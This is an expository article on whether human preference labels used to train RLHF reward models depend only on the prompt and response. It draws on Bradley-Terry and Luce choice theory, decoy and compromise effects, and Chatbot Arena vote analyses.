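# Whether human preferences between AI responses depend only on the prompt and the response

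## What does a reward model assume about human preferences?

A language model that has only learned to continue text will answer the same question well on some tries and badly on others. To make good answers more frequent, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train the model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to the choices. The reward model gives every response a single score, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

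A reward model scores a response using only the prompt and the response itself. Its input doesn't include who the evaluator was, which other responses the evaluator saw, or how often the language model gives that response. Leaving these out assumes that human preferences don't depend on them. Psychologists and economists had studied a version of this assumption for decades before anyone trained a chatbot.

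*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), divides the standard procedure into three stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, then fit the reward model to human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gives the language model's responses while keeping the language model close to its starting point. In the last stage, it helps to treat the language model as a policy, a rule π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x.

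### How labels become scores

The raw material is the pairwise label, a record that an evaluator, shown two responses to a prompt, chose one of them. Fitting scores to such records takes a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from strengths: each item i has a positive strength p_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, the rule for two responses to a prompt x becomes

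P(y₁ chosen over y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of choosing one response over the other equal the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Because only the gap affects the prediction, adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

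Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, adding a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. They then train the whole network to reduce a logistic loss, which for each label is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If response A scores two points above response B, the loss is 0.13 for a label that favours A and 2.13 for a label that favours B. If 60 evaluators in 100 choose A, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero and 0.93 at a gap of two. It is lowest, at 0.67, when the gap is 0.41, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 60% that A is chosen. Training therefore fits how often evaluators choose each response, as well as which one most of them prefer. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that if people's choices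 follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of labels grows.

Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind. For mathematics problems and other tasks with a checkable answer, developers also train reward models that predict whether a solution is correct, rather than whether someone would prefer it.

### How scores train a policy

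With the scores fixed, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself produces. π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and it measures how far the policy has moved. The constant β sets the price of moving. A response that the trained policy gives ten times as often as the starting model did pays a penalty of about 2.3β, so its score has to be high enough to earn that back. Raheja and Pochhi give the penalty several jobs. It discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, for instance, and it preserves some variety in the responses, so that β also affects how often each response appears.

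Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels in one step. Its implicit score for a response is the ratio of the new policy's probability to the starting model's. According to Azar and colleagues, ordinary RLHF makes two approximations. It assumes that one score per response can stand in for pairwise preferences, and that a reward model fitted to one set of responses will generalise to those the policy later produces. DPO avoids the second approximation but still relies heavily on the first, which is the assumption about people.

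### The assumption and its origin

A reward model assumes that a single function r(x, y) scores any response y to any prompt x, and that the Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores of any two responses to the same prompt into the probability that an evaluator chooses each one. The function does not depend on who is judging, what else the evaluator has seen, or what the policy usually produces.

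Reward models don't assume that all evaluators agree. Azar and colleagues define the probability of a label as an average over people, so a 60% preference for A may mean that six people in ten prefer it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows what kind of disagreement is compatible with the Bradley-Terry formula. In its account, each response has one true value, and each evaluator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the one with the higher total. This produces the Bradley-Terry formula if the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) for every pair. Evaluators can therefore disagree, but only through random noise around shared values. If half of them want short answers and the other half want thorough ones, they disagree a lot on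 pairs of unequal length and little on the rest, so the noise no longer has the same distribution for every pair.

The formula is a special case of a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this rule, each option a has a positive value v(a), and a person chooses a from a menu, the set of options on offer, with probability v(a) divided by the sum of the values of everything on the menu. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, note that the rule is equivalent to the multinomial logit model, which economists use to analyse choice data, and that neuroscientists fit it under the name of softmax. When the menu has two options and v(a) is written as e^r, the rule is the Bradley-Terry model.

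*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the rule into deep reinforcement learning. Evaluators compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A neural network gave a reward to each moment of a clip, and the difference between two clips' total rewards predicted which clip the person would choose. The paper describes the formula as following Bradley and Terry and as a special case of the choice rule of Luce and fellow psychologist Roger Shepard. It also compares the rewards with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

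This rule is a thin account of how people judge. Sun and colleagues note that neither this paper nor the best-known RLHF papers after it spelled out what the rule assumes about annotators. Christiano and colleagues treated the rule as approximate. They assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. This correction keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. They counted a tie as half a choice for each clip. When an evaluator marked two clips as impossible to compare, they dropped the comparison, though such a refusal might mean that no single scale fits.

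### Why developers accept it

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each of the many outputs the policy tries. Christiano and colleagues wrote that asking a person for each one would be prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward, their evaluators gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the experiments with real people took 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

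A single score also makes responses easier to rank. Ranking 100 responses takes 100 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, which might form a cycle where no response is best.

The greatest convenience of a reward model may be that it can score responses nobody has judged. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models from people's votes between pairs of answers. The leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average, which is ample for estimating one score per model. In a typical RLHF dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels, far too few to estimate each score separately. The reward model makes the problem tractable by predicting scores from features of the text, so that a label on one response also informs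 the scores of similar responses. This works only if each response has its own score, which stays the same from one comparison to the next.

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry form is unnecessary, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to pick out good ones, and an ordinary classifier can learn a ranking. A correct ranking is enough for choosing the best of several candidates. But the penalised objective above also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because each gain in score is offset by β times the distance the policy has to move. A ranking also still depends only on the responses, so replacing Bradley-Terry with a classifier relaxes the formula but keeps the assumption that people's preferences depend only on the prompt and the response.

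*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes three assumptions behind reward models as unrealistic. Two are familiar from older debates: that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C) and that evaluators are perfectly rational. The other is "context-independence", the assumption that a preference between two responses depends only on the prompt and those responses. The paper's reason for doubting this is that interaction between people and AI systems is dynamic, a claim it supports with citations to earlier work but does not measure. It does not discuss which responses the evaluator had to choose from. "Context" is also ambiguous here, since it could mean the evaluator's history, the alternatives on the screen or the policy's typical behavior, and each would affect the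 data differently.

### What two-response data can test

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that evaluators choose response A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The odds multiply because the score gaps add. Researchers can test this product rule with pairwise labels. Suppose evaluators choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and 70/30 ≈ 2.33, so the odds of A over C must be 1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 3.5, which is a probability of about 78%. If a large sample of evaluators chose A over C only 65% of the time, no assignment of scores to A, B and C would fit all three results.

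Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, who trace the rule to a 1965 work by Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes, state it in terms of cycles. The probability that A beats B, times the probability that B beats C, times the probability that C beats A, must equal the product for the opposite cycle. In this example, both products are about 0.093 (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.22 and 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.78). Circular choices can still occur under the rule, but only by chance, and both directions are equally likely. Checking this requires repeated labels on the same three responses, which a dataset that uses each response once does not contain.

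Luce's rule also makes a prediction that two-response data cannot test, however much is collected. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, the odds of choosing one option over another are the same in every set of options that contains both. With the numbers above, the values of A, B and C are in the ratio 3.5 to 2.33 to 1, so evaluators who see all three together should pick A 51% of the time, B 34% and C 15%. Suppose they instead pick A 40% of the time, B 45% and C 15%. B would then be chosen more often than A, even though most evaluators prefer A when they see only those two. This would violate IIA, but the pairwise labels would still satisfy the product rule, and a reward model fitted to them would show no error on any pair.

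This follows from how Luce stated his axiom: the probability of choosing a from a menu equals the probability of choosing a from a smaller menu inside it, times the probability that the choice from the larger menu falls within the smaller one. The only smaller menus inside a pair are single options, which leave nothing to choose, so for pairs the axiom is "vacuous", as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm put it. A test needs menus of different sizes, though it need not include every menu. In their example, people face the menu {a, b, c} and the pairs {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. If a beats d more often than b beats d, but people choose b more often than a from the menu of three, Luce's rule is false, even though nobody saw a and b alone together.

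The product rule can fail without a change of menu. Raheja and Pochhi say cyclical preferences arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons, as when an evaluator judges A against B on accuracy and B against C on tone.

### Four kinds of dependence

"Preferences depend on context" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

| What depends on what | Everyday example | Where it arises |
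|---|---|---|
| The choice, on the other responses shown | A diner who usually takes the cheap wine over the mid-priced one takes the mid-priced one when the list also has a very expensive bottle | In the evaluator |
| The choice, on responses seen earlier | After a morning of cramped flats, a buyer prefers a large plain flat to a small pretty one; the day before, she preferred the pretty one | In the evaluator |
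| The fitted score, on the sampling distribution | A tennis player who beats left-handers and loses to right-handers earns a high rating in a league full of left-handers | In the fitting |
| The preference, on the policy's own distribution of outputs | An office worker likes lasagne more than soup, until the canteen serves lasagne every day | In the evaluator |

The diner shows menu dependence, a change in how two options compare when the rest of the menu changes. This directly violates IIA. People may behave this way because an extra option gives them a standard of comparison or provides information about the others. The buyer sees the same menu on both days, but her experience before seeing it has changed, and a score computed only from the prompt and response can't account for that.

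The tennis player would have the same chance against each opponent in any league, but her results do not fit on one scale, so a rating system that must give her a single number gives a different one depending on whom she played. For a reward model, the counterpart of the league is the sampling distribution, the probabilities with which responses were drawn to be shown to evaluators. Azar and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the average log-odds of a response against opponents drawn from any distribution equal its score minus a constant that is the same for every response. Changing the opponents then shifts every average by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. These differences depend on the sampling distribution only when the labels do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, for whatever reason.

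The lasagne example also involves an evaluator, but her preference is about the whole run of meals. When she compares one plate of lasagne with one bowl of soup, she can answer honestly and consistently, and her answers may satisfy both the product rule and IIA. But the canteen can't learn from them that she would like the menu to vary, because no single comparison covered variety.

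## Why would a choice between two responses depend on the alternatives?

The economist Gérard Debreu published a counterexample to Luce's rule a year after the rule appeared. A listener is equally likely to choose a recording of a Debussy quartet or one of Beethoven's eighth symphony. The shop also has a recording of the symphony under a different conductor, and the listener has no preference between conductors. Any two of the three recordings split the listener's choices evenly, so Luce's rule must give all three the same value. It therefore predicts that when all three are available, the quartet's share falls from a half to a third. That seems wrong, because a second recording of the symphony gives someone who wants to hear Debussy no reason to switch. The quartet should keep about half the choices and the two symphony recordings should share the rest, which doubles the odds of choosing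 the quartet over either of them.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) recounts how economists later retold the story with a red bus and a blue bus. A commuter who drives half the time and takes the red bus half the time won't drive less because the company has painted some buses blue. The same could happen with three responses to a question about a spreadsheet. One gives only the formula, and the other two explain it step by step in nearly the same words. Evaluators who want an explanation split their votes between two responses, while those who want only the formula all vote for the same one.

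Under Luce's rule, a new option takes votes from each existing option in proportion to that option's share. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) report in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that marketing researchers generally agree that a new product takes more from the products it resembles. Managers who believe this make a new product as different as possible from the firm's existing ones.

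### Comparing what differs

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a process, elimination by aspects, that would split votes in this way. An aspect is a feature that an option has or lacks, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. An aspect that all the options share eliminates none of them, so only the aspects that distinguish the options affect the choice, as the lecture slides *Overview multi attribute probabilistic choice models* point out.

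Suppose evaluators give weight 3 to brevity, which only the short answer has, and weight 3 to completeness, which both long answers have. Long answer 1 also has a friendlier opening, with weight 0.1, and long answer 2 has a worked example, with weight 0.3. The table compares Tversky's process with Luce's rule. For Luce's rule, it uses values of 3 for the short answer, 3.1 for long answer 1 and 3.3 for long answer 2, so that the two theories agree whenever the short answer is compared with just one long answer.

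| Menu | Shares under elimination by aspects | Shares under Luce's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short, long 1 | 49%, 51% | 49%, 51% |
| Short, long 2 | 48%, 52% | 48%, 52% |
| Long 1, long 2 | 25%, 75% | 48%, 52% |
| Short, long 1, long 2 | 47%, 13%, 40% | 32%, 33%, 35% |

When evaluators compare the two long answers, completeness doesn't affect the choice because both have it. That leaves 0.3 for long answer 2 and 0.1 for long answer 1, so long answer 2 wins three times in four. The same advantage barely matters against the short answer, because that choice depends mostly on whether the evaluator wants a long answer at all. When evaluators choose among all three, the short answer keeps almost all its votes.

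Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that elimination by aspects includes Luce's rule as a special case. The two coincide when every aspect belongs either to all the options or to only one. One score per response is therefore a fair description of responses with little in common, but two answers sampled from the same language model usually have a lot in common.

Without its friendly opening, long answer 1 would have nothing that long answer 2 lacks, so it would lose to long answer 2 every time. Huber and colleagues point out that no single scale can represent these results. A response that always loses to another must be infinitely far below it on the scale. But each long answer sometimes beats the short answer and sometimes loses to it, so both must be a finite distance from the short answer, and therefore from each other.

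Random noise can produce the same pattern. Whatever makes an evaluator unusually fond of one long answer, such as having time to read, probably makes her fond of the other too, so the personal biases in Sun and colleagues' account would be correlated. Bakshi and colleagues assume normally distributed noise with the same variance σ² for every option. If the scores are s_i and s_j and the correlation between the two noise terms is ρ, then

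P(i chosen over j) = Φ( (s_i − s_j) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms, and it shrinks as ρ rises because subtraction cancels whatever the terms share. For a score gap of half of σ, the better response wins 64% of the time if the noise is uncorrelated and 87% of the time if the correlation is 0.9. Unless the three pairs among three responses all have the same correlation, no set of scores fits all three pairs except by coincidence. Correlation also explains the split votes on larger menus: the two long answers rise and fall together in an evaluator's estimation, so the second seldom wins when the first would have lost.

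Psychologists reported in the 1960s that, in two-way choices, people distinguish more sharply between options that are similar. Evaluators of long texts may not, because someone who skims two nearly identical answers may miss the differences and guess. Bakshi and colleagues cite a model of limited attention that predicts less decisive votes between options that are hard to tell apart. They suspect that the problem carries over to reward models, because the training data mix pairs of near-identical answers sampled from one policy with pairs from different models, but they leave this as a hypothesis.

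The attribute that matters most can also change from one comparison to another, as in Raheja and Pochhi's account of cyclical preferences. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) proposes that people compare two items on the few features where the items differ most, and weigh every feature only when none stands out. In one experiment it discusses, people picked the more compact of two legislative districts. They chose district A over B every time and B over C 67% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time. If people judged all three districts on a single scale, they should have chosen A over C at least as often as A over B, because C ranks below B. Bower and Balzano suggest that an irregular outline stands out when A is compared with either of the others, but not when B is compared with C. An evaluator might likewise judge two responses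 on tone if one of them is rude, and on accuracy if both are polite.

Bower and Balzano still assume one true ranking, which people would give if they could judge all the items at once. If they are right, the choices are a poor measure of a stable preference, and a developer could hope to correct the measurement. Tversky's theory does not include a true ranking that a developer could recover.

### One evaluator or many

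Near-copies can split votes even if every evaluator is perfectly consistent. Suppose there are one short answer and two nearly identical long ones. Half the evaluators always prefer the short answer, and the other half always prefer a long one, tossing a coin if both long answers are offered. With only one long answer offered, the vote is 50 to 50. With both, the short answer gets 50% and each long answer gets 25%. The odds of the short answer over a given long answer have doubled, as in Debreu's example, although no evaluator's preferences have changed.

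Elimination by aspects and correlated noise can both be read as describing differences between people. The weight of an aspect may be the share of people who look for it first, and the noise that two responses share may be a taste that only some people have. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their public vote data whether voters differ over attributes that related models share or similarity affects individual votes. The difference matters to a developer because recording who the evaluator was would help if people differ, while recording the alternatives shown would help if similarity affects individual votes.

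Regularity is the condition that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability that people choose one of the options already there. A population of people with consistent rankings always satisfies it, even if their rankings differ. Adding option C can draw votes from A or B, but it gives a person who ranks A above B no reason to switch to B. If B's share is higher among people who were offered C than among comparable people who weren't, some individuals must be comparing A and B differently when C is present.

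Luce's rule and elimination by aspects both imply regularity. In 1977, Luce remarked that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed. Huber and colleagues quote this remark, then describe their own experiment, which disconfirmed regularity.

### Decoys and middle options

Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets, with two attributes listed for each option. Every category had a target and a competitor, each better than the other on one attribute. Some sets of options also included a decoy, which was no better than the target on either attribute and worse on at least one, but still better than the competitor on one. Students chose one of the cars 44% of the time when the only alternative was its competitor and 66% of the time when a decoy was also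 available, an increase known as the attraction effect.

Huber and colleagues also tested the decoy effect within individuals. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. They had picked the decoy in only 2% of their original choices, but its presence had raised the target's share from 53% to 56%. Of the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor, 63% favoured the target when the decoy was present. The effect is much smaller than the difference between groups, and the researchers attribute this to students repeating their earlier answers.

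*The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Tversky. People chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. When a less attractive pen was added, only 2% took it, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46%.

Suppose response A is accurate but curt, and response B is friendly but leaves out a detail. A third response, B−, is as friendly as B but leaves out two details. The evaluator may find it hard to trade accuracy against friendliness, but she can see at once that B is better than B−. If this draws her towards B, B− has changed her choice even though she didn't pick it. By the near-copy argument, B− should take votes from B, but under the attraction effect it would add to them. Which happens seems to depend on whether the copy is obviously worse.

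Huber and colleagues consider several explanations. In their beer example, the decoy stretches the range of quality ratings on the menu from 20 points to 30, which makes the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller. People may also assume that the decoy is on the menu because other people like it. Or they may count how many times each option beats another on some attribute. The target and the competitor have one win each without the decoy, and adding it gives the target three wins and the competitor two.

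If an evaluator scores responses by counting how many alternatives each one beats on each attribute, adding a third response can reverse the choice between the first two, even if the evaluator cares about the same attributes throughout. Suppose each win on accuracy adds 0.6 to a response's score and each win on friendliness adds 0.4. If A is more accurate and B is friendlier, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add B−, which is slightly less friendly than B and less accurate than either A or B. A beats both of the others on accuracy and scores 1.2. B beats both on friendliness, for 0.8, and beats B− on accuracy, for 0.6, so B wins with 1.4. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) derives the attraction effect in a related way, from changes in the options' ranks on a fixed set of attributes.

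Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, argues that people who are unsure what they want look for the choice that is easiest to defend. One such defense is that an option is better than another in every way, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In his study of 372 students, a beer received 31% of choices when there was only one alternative, 43% when it dominated a third beer, and 19% when its rival dominated the third beer. The effect was stronger among students who expected their classmates to evaluate their choices. It might also be stronger among evaluators who have to defend their labels to a supervisor.

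The same reasoning led Simonson to predict a compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. A calculator with 16 functions was chosen 48% of the time when it was the middle of three and 26% when it was at one end. Across 11 products, being in the middle added 17.5 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of them. Expecting an evaluation made little difference this time. A 200-word response might also be chosen more often if the alternatives are 50 and 800 words long.

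For calculator batteries, Simonson described a third option but marked it as unavailable, so the students were always choosing between the same two batteries. One lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion, and the other 14 hours with a 4% chance. The 12-hour battery got 66% of choices when the unavailable option made it the middle one and 40% when it was not in the middle. The unavailable battery couldn't take choices away from either of the others, so a mixture of consistent tastes doesn't explain the result. The students might have inferred from the extra option what batteries are normally like, but Simonson limited this by printing the range of each attribute across the market.

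In 1993 Tversky and Simonson put these effects into one model. An option's value depends partly on the option itself and partly on its advantages and disadvantages relative to each of the other options. A disadvantage counts for more than an advantage of the same size, and large disadvantages count for disproportionately more. This favours the middle option, which has only moderate disadvantages against its neighbours, while each extreme has a large one against the other extreme. A decoy helps the target because it gives the target an extra advantage and no extra disadvantage.

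A choice can depend on the alternatives without being a mistake. Huber and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a diner may have a rule never to order the most expensive dish. An evaluator who avoids the longest response on the screen follows an equally clear rule, and no fixed score for each response can express it.

### Do long texts work the same way?

Each beer and calculator was described by two numerical attributes, and critics argue that the attraction effect depends on the numbers. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) cites three papers that found no attraction effect in naturalistic choices without numerical descriptions (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014; Yang and Lynn, 2014; Trendl, Stewart and Mullett, 2021). People who taste a drink or look at a photograph of a hotel room have no quality scores to subtract from each other.

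Describing the options with numbers doesn't guarantee an attraction effect either. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* reports an experiment with lotteries in which a decoy failed to help its target and may even have pushed people towards the other lottery. Simonson cites two earlier studies that did find the effect with gambles, in which participants played one of their chosen gambles and received the proceeds. He also reports that explaining more fully what the attribute values meant weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, studied beer, cars and television sets and found that seven variables explained much of the variation in the size of the effect, including how meaningful the information was, how much people knew about the product, and how similar the decoy seemed to the target.

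A long response is more like the hotel photograph than the beer, because it has no printed score for accuracy and the evaluator has to read it and form an impression. Two 500-word answers will usually each be better in some respect, so neither dominates, and an evaluator may not notice when one does. Huber and colleagues expected a decoy to work less well when people had to check both attributes to see that it was inferior. On this evidence, the attraction effect should be weak for most sets of long responses.

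The attraction effect could still appear in some labelling tasks. Evaluators who rate accuracy, tone and completeness from 1 to 5 before choosing have numbers to compare. Dominance is also easy to see if two programs are identical except that one fails to run, or if two answers to an arithmetic problem share every step but the last. Evaluators can see a response's length before reading it, so the compromise effect may apply to length even if the attraction effect does not apply to quality.

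The objection barely weakens the near-copy argument, because the recordings in Debreu's example had no numerical attributes. Evaluators only have to notice the few details that differ, and votes will split between two similar responses if some people want that kind of response.

### Writing the menu into the score

One notation covers all these effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write the utility of option j on a menu S as

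u_j(S) = v_j + Σ v_j(k) + Σ v_j(k, l) + …

Here v_j is the option's intrinsic utility. The next sum adds a term for each other option k on the menu, the sum after that adds one for each pair of other options, and so on for larger groups. The probability of choosing j is e^(u_j(S)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all options on the menu. If all the terms after v_j are zero, this is Luce's rule.

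The effects differ in which terms are non-zero. The term v_j(k) is positive when k is a decoy that helps the target j, and negative when k is a similar option that takes votes from j. In the compromise effect, v_j(k, l) is positive when j is the middle option between extremes k and l. Debreu's example follows if all three recordings have an intrinsic utility of zero and each symphony reduces the other's utility by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The quartet then gets half the choices and each symphony gets a quarter.

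With only two options on the menu, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

(v_A − v_B) + (v_A(B) − v_B(A)).

The two symphonies lower each other's utility by the same amount, so the second bracket is zero and the effect doesn't change pairwise labels. If the second bracket isn't zero, only the total can be inferred from the labels. A reward model's score for A may then include a boost that came from being shown next to B, and if no set of scores can absorb these terms across all pairs, the product rule fails. For evaluators to tell near-copies apart more sharply, the second bracket has to favour the better one, and an equal penalty for both leaves it at zero.

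The formula can represent any pattern of choice probabilities, so it explains nothing unless its terms are restricted. Each option has eight terms on a menu of four and 512 on a menu of ten. Intrinsic utility can't be inferred directly from choices either, because that would require a menu with only one option, where there is no choice to observe.

### What the evaluator saw earlier

People's ratings of options shown alone may not agree with their choices between them. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among people who saw only one, those who saw the smaller one offered more. Anyone can tell that a cover is torn, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until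 they see 20,000 beside it.

The same could happen with two answers to a question about tax deductions, one that covers four deductions in polished prose and one that covers nine in a clumsy list. An evaluator who sees both can tell that the first is incomplete. If she sees only the polished answer, she may notice the prose but not know how many deductions there are. Pairwise labels record the side-by-side judgment, but chatbot users usually see one response at a time. A reward model fitted to the labels may therefore favour the clumsy list even if most users, seeing either answer alone, would be happier with the polished one.

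Evaluators judge even a response shown alone against whatever they have read before. In the range-frequency theory that psychologist Allen Parducci published in 1965, a rating is a weighted average of two positions. The range position is how far the item lies between the worst and best items seen, and the frequency position is the share of the other items that rank below it. Huber and colleagues drew on Parducci's findings to explain decoys. In their account, widening the range makes a fixed difference look smaller, and adding items between two others makes those two look further apart.

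Suppose an evaluator has seen six responses whose quality, on some outside measure, is 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80. The response at 60 lies two-thirds of the way from worst to best and ranks above four of the other five. If its rating weights position and rank equally, the rating is (0.67 + 0.8) / 2, or about 0.73. Developers then improve the model, and the six scores become 20, 60, 70, 75, 78 and 80. The worst and best scores are unchanged, but the response at 60 now ranks above only one other. Its rating falls to about 0.43, although its text is the same.

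Pairwise labels depend less than ratings on what else the evaluator has seen. If quality has only one dimension, that context can change the distance between two responses on the scale, and therefore how often evaluators choose the better one, but it can't change their order.

With two dimensions, the evaluator's preference can also reverse. For example, response A might score 60 for detail and 50 for readability, while response B scores 50 and 60. The responses she has recently seen range from 40 to 80 on detail and from 0 to 100 on readability. A's ten-point lead on detail covers a quarter of the range she is used to, while B's ten-point lead on readability covers a tenth, so if she judges by range, she picks A. If an update to the model swaps these two ranges, she picks B. In Tversky and Simonson's model, the weight a person gives each attribute similarly depends partly on the trade-offs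 she has seen before. If the developers pool equal numbers of labels from before and after the update, the reward model will score A and B about equally, which doesn't match her preference in either period.

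## Do labels on model outputs show this dependence?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous answers and vote for one or call a tie. The site turns these votes into one Bradley-Terry score per model. Because each vote compares only two answers, the votes can test the product rule but not IIA. The near-copy argument implies that the product rule should fail between models that resemble each other. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024.

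Meta's Llama 3, for example, comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger model won 64.7% of the 7,797 non-tied votes between them. The product rule predicts 60.3%, based on the two models' results against the many opponents they shared. The larger model's lead in log-odds is 0.61, about 1.45 times the predicted 0.42.

Bakshi and colleagues call this property decisiveness. They measure it by adding a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

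log-odds of i over j = k · (s_i − s_j)

Here s_i and s_j are the two models' scores, and k is 1 for unrelated models by definition. When k is above 1, votes are more one-sided than the scores predict. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and 70% to 76%.

Votes alone can't determine a separate multiplier for every pair. Suppose evaluators choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time. The log-odds are about 1, 1 and 3, but under the product rule the third would be 2. Neighbouring scores could be one point apart, with votes between A and C 1.5 times as decisive as usual, or they could be 1.5 points apart, with votes on the other two pairs only two-thirds as decisive. Both explanations fit the votes perfectly. Bakshi and colleagues cite a proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026) that pairwise data can't identify the full pattern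 of correlations between options. Bakshi's team therefore sorted the pairs by the models' public names and descriptions before looking at any votes, and estimated one multiplier for each kind of relation.

| Relation | Example | Model pairs | Multiplier, ties dropped (95% interval) | Multiplier, ties as half wins | Multiplier in newer votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | Two dated releases of GPT-4 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.19 | 1.24 |
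| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| One lab, different generations | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.06 | 1.17 |

In the main data, votes are more decisive when the models are more closely related, as expected if the noise is correlated. This barely affects the leaderboard's order because about 89% of votes compare unrelated models. But a developer deciding whether to release a new version wants to know how it does against the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, estimating this from votes against other models leaves an error of about 2.5 percentage points, however many votes the developer collects.

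### Checks on the Arena result

Similarity seems to explain the multipliers above 1 better than launch timing does. Timing could matter because Arena shows new models heavily in their first weeks, often against their predecessors, and both voters and models change over time. If it explained the result, unrelated models that arrived together should also have a multiplier above 1. Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 0.99 for the 387 unrelated pairs that entered Arena within 14 days of each other. Giving every model a new score each week barely changes the results, and dropping each model's first four weeks raises the multiplier for versions to 1.64.

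The multipliers also stay above 1 when the data are limited to English prompts, to code, or to everything except code, and when the 13 models whose place in a family was a judgment call are excluded. The result doesn't depend on estimating scores and multipliers together, either. Bakshi and colleagues compared each pair's direct votes with the prediction from shared opponents, so that no vote counted on both sides. The direct log-odds were 0.99 times the predicted ones for unrelated models, 1.28 times for versions, 1.23 times for sizes, and 1.10 times for models from one lab.

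Voters call a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. When voters do pick a winner between near-copies, the results are more lopsided. Counting each tie as half a win for each side brings the multipliers closer to 1. Christiano and colleagues treated ties this way when they fitted their reward model, so a developer who does the same should expect a smaller distortion than the original multipliers suggest.

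The newer votes in the table come from a release of 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. Taken together, the three multipliers differ from 1 (p = 0.004). But the release has only a thirteenth of the votes, and under the main analysis's stricter vote threshold, each multiplier's interval reaches or nearly reaches 1. The newer data support the original finding but are not strong enough to establish it on their own.

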